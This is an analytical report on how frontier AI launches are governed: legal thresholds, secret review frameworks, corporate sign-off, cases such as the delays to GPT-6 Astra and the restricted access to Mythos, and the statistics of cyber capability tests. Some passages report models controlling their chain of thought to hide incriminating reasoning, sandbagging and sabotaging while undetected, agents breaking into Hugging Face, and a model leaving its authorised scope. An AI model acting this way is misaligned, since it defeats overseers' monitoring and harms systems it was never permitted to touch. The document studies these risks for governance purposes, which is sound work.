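The EU's one-third rule measures how much a company changed a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. If A's maker had applied the same 3×10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 6×10^23 FLOP, it would have used half as much compute as the original training and become the provider of a new model. It avoids that status because it chose B, which is far more capable.

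Revenue thresholds spare small companies costs they may struggle to pay, but a new laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a model with 5×10^26 FLOP and have almost no sales. In California, it would have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but not publish risk assessments. The civil penalties in the California and New York laws would not apply to it either. A company whose revenue grew from $400 million to $3 billion in a year would also avoid the extra duties until the following January, because the laws use the previous year's revenue. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that they may then need to act again.

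Capability triggers track the actual risk most closely, and a well-designed one would catch A. But somebody has to test the product first, often just before launch, and the result depends on the tests. The threshold under Executive Order 14409 also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that helped novices make biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

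Harm triggers don't require the developer to predict anything, but they come too late to affect the launch, and the states set the thresholds very high. If a customer used A to steal $5 million from a retailer, no state AI law would require the developer to report it.

A sensible law would use compute to decide which developers must test early, and capability to decide which products need closer review, whoever made them. The EU comes closest because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold. But it designates general-purpose models, so an agent like A can be missed if its capabilities come mainly from its tools. Until the laws improve, A's maker should notify B's maker and offer the government a short account of its tests before launch, though it probably has no duty to do either.

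### Arguments over secrecy and voluntary participation

Keeping the cyber benchmark classified makes sense for security. Its tasks could give attackers ideas about valuable targets and reveal what US agencies can and can't do. Developers who knew the tasks could also train a model to do badly on them and so avoid a designation without making the model safer.

This reason is much weaker for the framework itself, which the government has not classified. Officials could publish the steps, contacts, confidentiality terms and expected timetable without revealing any of the tests. The three developers that reviewed a draft already know at least some of this information.

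According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. The White House showed it to selected companies in August, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers.

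A late government warning is a particular problem for developers who publish their weights. A company that keeps its weights private can release a model to a few partners, receive the warning and tighten the safeguards before the public launch. An open-weight developer has no such opportunity, so it needs to know the requirements earlier than anyone. It also usually has no partner release, so a 30-day notice period counted back from that release would have no date to start from.

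The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It also notes that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for partners based on what they do. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

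These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would be less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. They could catch technical mistakes but might be reluctant to challenge a designation their sponsor wanted. Published criteria for partners seem easier to adopt and would address a separate worry. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners to punish companies it is in conflict with.

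Supporters of voluntary participation argue that it gives agencies early access without slowing ordinary releases. Victoria Espinel, head of a software trade group, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach" in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. A voluntary process can also start before Congress passes a law, and developers may share more about a model's weaknesses if they don't fear that officials will block its release.

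Developers with the most to hide can decline a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the criteria may be too narrow, or the review too short, to identify the risks. And if agencies collect sensitive details of many models in one place, attackers will have a reason to target it.

On the day of the order, OpenAI called for the government to go further and create a binding national framework, with mandatory CAISI tests of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suggests that the proposal reflects both real safety concerns and OpenAI's business interests, because a large company can afford a compulsory review more easily than a small competitor can. CAISI would need much more than $10 million a year to test every such model without delaying releases for lack of staff.

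Participation may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. According to Mondaq, the order seems intended to achieve much the same result as mandatory approval, and the June export directive against Anthropic adds to the pressure to participate. That pressure may bring in the largest laboratories, but it does little to bring in a company such as A's maker, which would have to volunteer for a review whose terms it has never seen.

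## Who signs off, and what happened at real launches

Requirements to notify the government rarely stop a launch. Most of the rules let a developer release its model once it has filed the right documents, so someone inside the company makes the final decision. The checklist's sign-off section should record who that person was, what evidence they saw and who could have overruled them.

### How a decision reaches the top

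Before OpenAI launches a model, staff test it and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, leaders from across the company, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper tests. If it has crossed one, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose different conditions.

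The group advises, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether to launch and accepts the remaining risk. That person can decide without the group's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes final decisions within the group.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, announced in May 2024, can demand reports and reverse decisions. OpenAI (2025) describes it as overseeing major model releases, but the framework sets no minimum amount of information that the committee must see before each launch. If the committee learned of a problem from a summary two weeks after release, it could still reverse the decision, but much of the harm might already have happened.

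To meet its legal duties, OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. The list of conditions is worth copying because it gives a later reviewer something specific to check.

In an update for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described a joint board with Microsoft that approved either company's deployments above a certain capability threshold. The decision process in the 2025 framework does not include a vote by any outside company.

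Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy. Staff prepared reports on capabilities and safeguards. The two executives shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies must find a model's safety case adequate before general release. The company has named a council on AGI safety and another on responsibility and safety as possible reviewers.

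All three routes therefore keep the decision inside the company. They differ most in how easily an outsider could identify the person responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic assigned the decision to named offices, while a council's decision can leave no one person accountable.

### Independence, dissent and the power to delay

Suppose A's product manager has promised customers a launch on 1 March. On 20 February, a tester finds that the ownership check accepted false proof in three of 20 attempts. If the tester reports to the product manager, the easiest outcome is a note that the team will fix the check after launch. Even an honest product manager may find reasons to think that three failures are not many.

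A reviewer outside the launch team has less to lose from a delay and is more likely to ask for a test that the team didn't think of. But an independent reviewer who can't delay the launch achieves little, because the team can wait until the launch date arrives. A written dissent makes the decision-maker address the objection, though it doesn't stop the launch. After an incident, the company can also use it to check whether the objector was right.

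Under OpenAI's framework, the company keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. The framework does not mention recording minority views within the group, so a 5–4 recommendation and a unanimous one could look the same to the chief executive.

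Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff have also had more power to stop research. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November safety policy, a new "Control Room" can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These powers cover models in use inside the company, and the framework has no equivalent rule that lets staff delay a public launch.

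The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts that team as the third safety structure OpenAI has dismantled, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. In July, OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation, and its head of safety left. Safety staff who work beside researchers may see problems sooner, but they may also report to a manager whose main task is to finish the next model, a conflict that a separate review should avoid.

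Outside assessors could make up for part of this. In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The assessors work on site, so they should see more than a reader of the system card, but OpenAI still decides whether to launch.

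### Sign-off at the maker of Product A

A company with $40 million in revenue has no safety advisory group, and the same engineer may build the agent, test it and want it released. The company can still assign the main roles to different people.

| Role | Person | Task or power |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Security engineer who does not report to the product manager | Tests the agent as sold and writes up failures as well as successes |
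| Challenges the evidence | Two outside testers | Try to make A attack code without permission |
| Advises | Head of security | Makes a written recommendation; anyone on the review may attach a dissent, which nobody else may edit |
| Decides | Chief executive | Accepts the remaining risk in writing, with any conditions |
| Can delay | Head of security | Holds the launch for up to ten working days without anyone's permission |
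| Can overrule | Director who does not work for the company | Reads the recommendation and any dissent before launch, and can reverse the decision |

Two testers at $2,000 a day each would cost $40,000 for ten working days, or 0.1% of the company's yearly revenue. The ten-day limit prevents one cautious person from blocking the product forever, but gives the company enough time to repair an ownership check. The export reviewer signs the licence analysis separately.

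The small company's one advantage is that its chief executive can read the whole file in an afternoon and talk to the person who ran the tests. At a large developer, the evidence passes through several summaries, each of which can weaken a warning.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's hold on Astra, announced on 7 August, shows how a precautionary rating can change a launch. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), this was partly a response to a July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the company discovered only a week later.

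OpenAI lifted the hold in stages. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, when it confirmed the Critical rating. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

By then, the company had evidence that the safeguards had improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including classifiers and stricter limits for accounts that seem risky, had to catch the remaining 8.5%. The model refuses advanced cyber work for ordinary users. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to those functions first and planned wider access for defenders later.

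OpenAI also knew that one safeguard had weakened. It monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Astra could control this text better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

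OpenAI's defence is that Astra did these things under instruction and respected security limits more often than Sol in other tests. This is reasonable up to a point, but the second claim relies on tests that a model could pass by hiding its behaviour, which Astra had become better at doing. OpenAI released the model anyway and added monitoring to all external use with tools. A good sign-off record would state this trade-off and explain why the approver accepted it.

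OpenAI's announcements don't name the person who approved the release. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone he designated should have approved it. The public also can't see what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether anyone disagreed.

The Astra case is good evidence that a written threshold can make a company delay a valuable product and use more computation for monitoring. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. The case is weaker evidence that the result was safe, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the published tests and judged the safeguards sufficient.

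### Restricted access to Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models

A developer can also release a powerful model to selected customers only. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic decided against a general release and offered access for defensive work. Fortune (2026) describes the users as a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks. Anthropic added another 150 organisations on 2 June.

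Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold at the time, so the company imposed this restriction at its own discretion. That helped in this case, but it leaves outsiders with no published test for when Anthropic should do the same again.

OpenAI's restricted-access programme, Daybreak, has more than one tier. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, while Daybreak Red covers authorised penetration testing (attacks on a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model had also helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

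These numbers are a good argument for restricted access, because it lets defenders repair the flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI had already sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. A criminal with the same access could have kept them secret. For a product such as A, whose customers pay for exploits, a vetted programme is probably safer than open sales with more refusals, since refusals would remove the function customers want.

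Such programmes tend to grow, though. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to every approved Daybreak Red customer within weeks. If each member organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be about 5% with 50 members and 18% with 200. Nobody knows the real figure, but US officials reportedly suspected in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

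Each large expansion of access should need its own sign-off. The original approver accepted the risk of releasing the product to a particular group of users. Releasing it to a group four times as large is a different decision, even if the model hasn't changed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Meta's Muse

Decisions not to launch are harder to study. In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The concern was what the model might do on its own, with or without a malicious user.

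A checklist that covers only misuse could miss this fault. If B had the same fault, A might scan a neighbouring company's server while working on a customer's code, even though the customer had given honest proof of ownership. A's maker should therefore test whether the agent stays within its permitted targets, and failing that test should be enough to stop the launch.

Meta's case is less informative. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was responding to calls for the whole industry to slow down, and the delay supported his argument that companies could manage this themselves. The delay may have been justified, but his remark is not much evidence of how Meta decides. Outsiders would need to know the test result that caused the delay, the date and the condition for lifting it.

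### Short tests and late reports

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week, and that staff had planned a launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the period was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. It published the system card in August, almost three months after launch. The tests didn't find a dangerous ability, so the speed may have caused no harm, but a bad result on the sixth day would have left almost no time to respond.

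Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. The company treated the experimental stage as a way to get feedback before the full release, but anyone who wanted to misuse the model already had access to it.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, and researchers at rival companies publicly criticised it. The company published a model card in August. A missing report doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests, but it does prevent outsiders from telling the difference.

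In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework requires at that level. The dispute was over the framework's wording, but California law requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so a breach could also violate state law.

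OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. The framework partly supports each side. Its description of the cyber risk refers to a model with both cyber capability and long-range autonomy, but the safeguard requirement beside it, which applies to large-scale internal deployment, has no autonomy condition. Another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model rated High, also without that condition. The Midas Project's reading seems closer to the wording of the requirement, though OpenAI's may well be closer to the intent behind it.

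OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by writing the condition into the requirement. A's maker should check its own form for the same fault by asking someone who didn't write the draft to read it and say which safeguards a High rating requires. If the answer differs from what the author meant, the author should revise the text before launch.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It removed that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and the risk of catastrophe is serious.

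Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that one company could not meet some of the strongest security requirements without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

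Critics saw the change as Anthropic dropping its most important promise just as it became hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, warned that without fixed stopping points, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's own judgements. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so the condition would not be met when pressure to cut corners is greatest.

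Anthropic's argument is stronger for training than for release. If a competitor already offers an equally dangerous model to the public, one company's pause prevents little harm. But a developer rarely knows how its unreleased model compares with its rivals' unreleased models, and each developer can cite the others as a reason to continue. A promise to pause if two named competitors also paused would address Anthropic's argument better than no promise, although competitors who agreed to this would have to consider competition law.

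Anthropic restricted Mythos only two months after the change, so ending the pledge did not stop it from holding back a model. The restriction was a smaller sacrifice than a pause in training would have been, because Anthropic could keep developing the model and work with paying partners. A better test would be a model that Anthropic considers unsafe to develop further while a rival is about to overtake it, but there is no public case of this.

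### Which decisions become public

These launches are not a representative sample. The public can see every model a company releases, but it learns of a cancelled one only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but this doesn't cover models it didn't deploy. Disagreements within a company are even harder to see, and the press may report the ones a safety team loses but not the ones it wins.

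These cases don't show how often reviews stop dangerous products, because five public delays could come from six serious warnings or from 60. The stated reason for a delay may also be incomplete, since a company short of computing power or worried about a rival's launch has other reasons to wait. Even for Astra, where the record is unusually detailed, outsiders can't know whether anyone would have used an unrestricted version for a serious attack.

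Developers could fix part of this without revealing trade secrets. Once a year, each could publish how many reviews ended in approval, approval with conditions, delay or refusal, and how often the decision-maker went against the reviewers' advice. If a company reported 40 approvals and no delays, readers would have reason to question whether its reviews were thorough.

### The White House Accord

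On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page agreement has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
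- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor

The government met the companies on 3 December to set dates. Reuters reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

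The order of the dates is a little odd, because an auditor that starts work in December may have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. Its first report could still usefully describe which controls exist and which don't, but a finding that all the controls "work as intended" would mean very little.

The Accord also allows different kinds of outside checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it as calling for an external "auditor or evaluator". An evaluator might test a model, while an auditor might check whether staff followed the company's process. A developer needs both, because staff can pass an audit by following a weak process.

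Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. It quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university, sees the Accord as balancing regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

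For OpenAI, the fourth layer formally adds little, since its board committee can already reverse a launch. It could matter more at a company whose directors have had no regular reports on model risk. The Accord would be much stronger if it required the auditor's findings to reach the board committee before a launch and allowed the committee to delay the launch. As written, it requires the committee to make sure that the company fixes the problems the committee hears about, but it doesn't require the company to fix them before releasing the model.

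The signatories also plan to meet regularly to develop common standards, which carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies can reduce that risk by agreeing on how to test and audit models while each decides separately when to release its own models.

A's maker did not sign the Accord and has no duty to follow it. Its own sign-off plan includes outside testers and an independent director, who would do much of what the third and fourth layers do. The director would see the evidence before the launch.

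## Capability tests behind the ratings

Whoever approves a launch relies on the ratings in the capability table, which depend on tests. For cyber capabilities, testers mainly use isolated exercises, attacks on real software and simulated attacks on whole networks.

### Three kinds of cyber test

Capture-the-flag challenges are isolated exercises in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target system. The model succeeds if it exploits a weakness and retrieves the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). No model could complete the expert-level tasks before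 April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Tests on real software are closer to an attacker's work. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw, the patch and debugging tools, and tries to build a working attack. OpenAI allows five attempts per flaw and checks for 16 milestones. If the model manages to run code of its choice in any attempt, the flaw counts as fully solved. Otherwise, the score is the share of milestones the model reached across all five attempts.

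Partial credit can make a score misleading. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing any full exploits. The strongest models completed 20 of 41 on average. From the percentage alone, a reader might think Kimi K3 could exploit about a third of the flaws.

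FrontierCyber, a test from the security company Irregular, gives a model a goal on current software or hardware in which no flaw has been planted. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 39% of the Hard ones and only 30% of the Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. The difficulty labels are therefore a poor basis for a rating, except perhaps at the top, where neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

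A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to link many steps into one attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It has four subnets with around 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database.

| Test | Task | Measure of success | Tools and limits | Attempts | Safeguards |
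|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level exercises | Exploit a weakness to retrieve a flag | Share of attempts that succeed | Up to 50 million tokens | 5 per task | Not stated |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser flaw into a working attack | Milestones reached, out of 16 | Source code, patch, debugging tools | 5 per flaw in OpenAI's tests | System-level safeguards off for US models in the government tests |
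| FrontierCyber | Reach a security goal on real software or hardware | Share of 226 challenges solved | Sandbox with no public internet | Not stated | Not stated |
| The Last Ones | Take over a simulated company network | Full completions; average steps | Access to the network; 100 million tokens | 10 for most models | System-level safeguards off for US models in the joint test with CAISI |

(Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

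A reviewer should ask about any "not stated" entry before relying on the score, since refusals can lower it.

### Results on the 32-step network

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, although an earlier report had put the figure at 2 of 10.

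Later models have done better still. In July, an early version of Claude Opus 5 finished 8 of 10 attempts, according to AISI findings quoted in onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model that it did not specifically train for cyber tasks. A developer therefore can't skip the cyber tests just because it built a model for other work.

| Model | Finished | Average steps | 95% interval for the true success rate |
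|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 | – | 49% to 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 2% to 40% |

AISI also has a seven-step range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

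### What ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table are wide because ten attempts are very few. They come from the Wilson method, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a small sample. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The model could plausibly fail about nine times in ten or succeed more than half the time. An "exact" method gives a wider interval, from 7% to 65%.

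The improvement from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is also weak evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview was stronger. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The later version probably was stronger, since it also finished Cooling Tower for the first time. A tester would need roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

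A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to do the task. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that it fails ten attempts in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A tester would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or 299 attempts if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

An attacker may not need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. This only helps an attacker who can keep trying after a failure, for example because nobody notices it. A rating should therefore state both the success rate per attempt and how many attempts a realistic attacker would get.

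The average number of steps completed distinguishes a model that regularly reaches step 28 from one that stops at step 5, even if both fail all ten attempts. A hundred runs of The Last Ones would measure a model's performance on that network very precisely, but would reveal little about whether it could attack other networks, such as a hospital's or a bank's.

### CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models

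CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Attackers can download the open-weight ones, so these evaluations help set the baseline for an uplift rating.

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1, it trailed the best US models most in software engineering and cyber. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement, especially in cyber and mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes an April 2026 test in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across all the areas tested.

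Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average in July, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. One success in ten attempts is enough to change the baseline for small, poorly defended networks, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep trying.

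CAISI combines results from many tasks into one scale that accounts for how hard each task is. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 20% chance of success would rise to about 71%. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

AISI found a smaller gap in its own tests of a recent open-weight model. The model performed like a leading model from February 2026 on isolated tasks and like one from November 2025 on the ranges, which put it four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A developer that compares its product with last year's open-weight models could easily overstate the uplift its product provides.

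### How Astra's scores became a Critical rating

OpenAI's recent system card for Astra shows in detail how test results become a rating. The company retired two cyber tests it had used to assess High capability because models had become too good at them. It then adopted four public benchmarks and two internal ones, along with tests led by its own experts and outside work by Irregular.

Astra scored much higher than Sol on almost all of these tests. On SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering on 262 program files, Astra solved 99.2% at least once in four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain and connect models. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one.

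The rating did not follow automatically from these scores. OpenAI lists warning scores for its biology tests but no pass mark for its cyber tests. The Critical level covers attacks on many hardened systems without human help, which the expert-led tests address most directly.

In those tests, OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had source code, common security tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents it could assign parts of the task). It took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. An attack on the core of an operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

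OpenAI therefore had to decide whether the request to adapt the attack counted as human intervention. The request contained no technical hint, so treating the attack as autonomous seems reasonable. A stricter reviewer could object that people, not the model, noticed the first target was too easy.

Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with the rating. Irregular found that Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets, definitions of "hardened" or amounts of computing time. Irregular also tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts let it use the web.

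OpenAI was right to give its own successes more weight when deciding whether the model has the ability. A working attack proves that the model can succeed under some conditions, which a tester whose attempt failed may simply not have found. Publishing the number of targets tried, including failures, would help readers judge how often such attacks succeed, without revealing any flaws.

### Weak elicitation

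Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do by giving it suitable instructions, tools and computing time. If this is done poorly, a dangerous model can look safe.

A token limit can make a model look less capable than it is, as GPT-5.5's results on AISI's six longest narrow tasks show. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

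Models were also still improving on The Last Ones when they reached the 100-million-token limit. A score of 3 in 10 therefore applies to that token budget, and an attacker who can afford more tokens might do better.

Developers usually try to raise a model's score with larger budgets, better scaffolds and versions of the model that don't refuse. These methods often work, but removing refusals does not guarantee the highest score. In OpenAI's test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, a version of Astra without refusals scored 0.35, while the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI used the higher score. Doing so is sensible for any developer that has both versions, although it will sometimes overstate the model's ability because the scores are noisy.

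Testers can also overstate the risk. An expert team that spends $50,000 on one attack may show something that few criminals could afford to repeat. But costs fall quickly. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost roughly a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. The test record should include the budget so that later reviewers can judge who could afford the attack by then.

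### Saturated and memorised tests

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried, so the benchmark could not measure how much more capable the next model would be.

Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell from 100% to 39%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could be harder. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during this test, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

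Fresh tests work only temporarily. Flaws from summer 2026 will probably be in the training data of later models, so developers need to keep finding new ones. A developer can run both the old and new tests on at least two models before retiring the old test, to keep scores comparable.

Changes to scoring can also catch shortcuts. ExploitGym, which contains 869 challenges, gives credit only if the model takes control of the target and a separate AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. Its latest version also keeps the test environment offline. Human checks remain useful because clues can leak in unexpected places. In one biology test, OpenAI did not tell the models how many correct answers there were, but some versions worked it out from a label that included "single_true".

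AISI has a similar problem estimating how quickly cyber ability is growing. It measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI can't say confidently by how much, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and both models solve nearly all of them.

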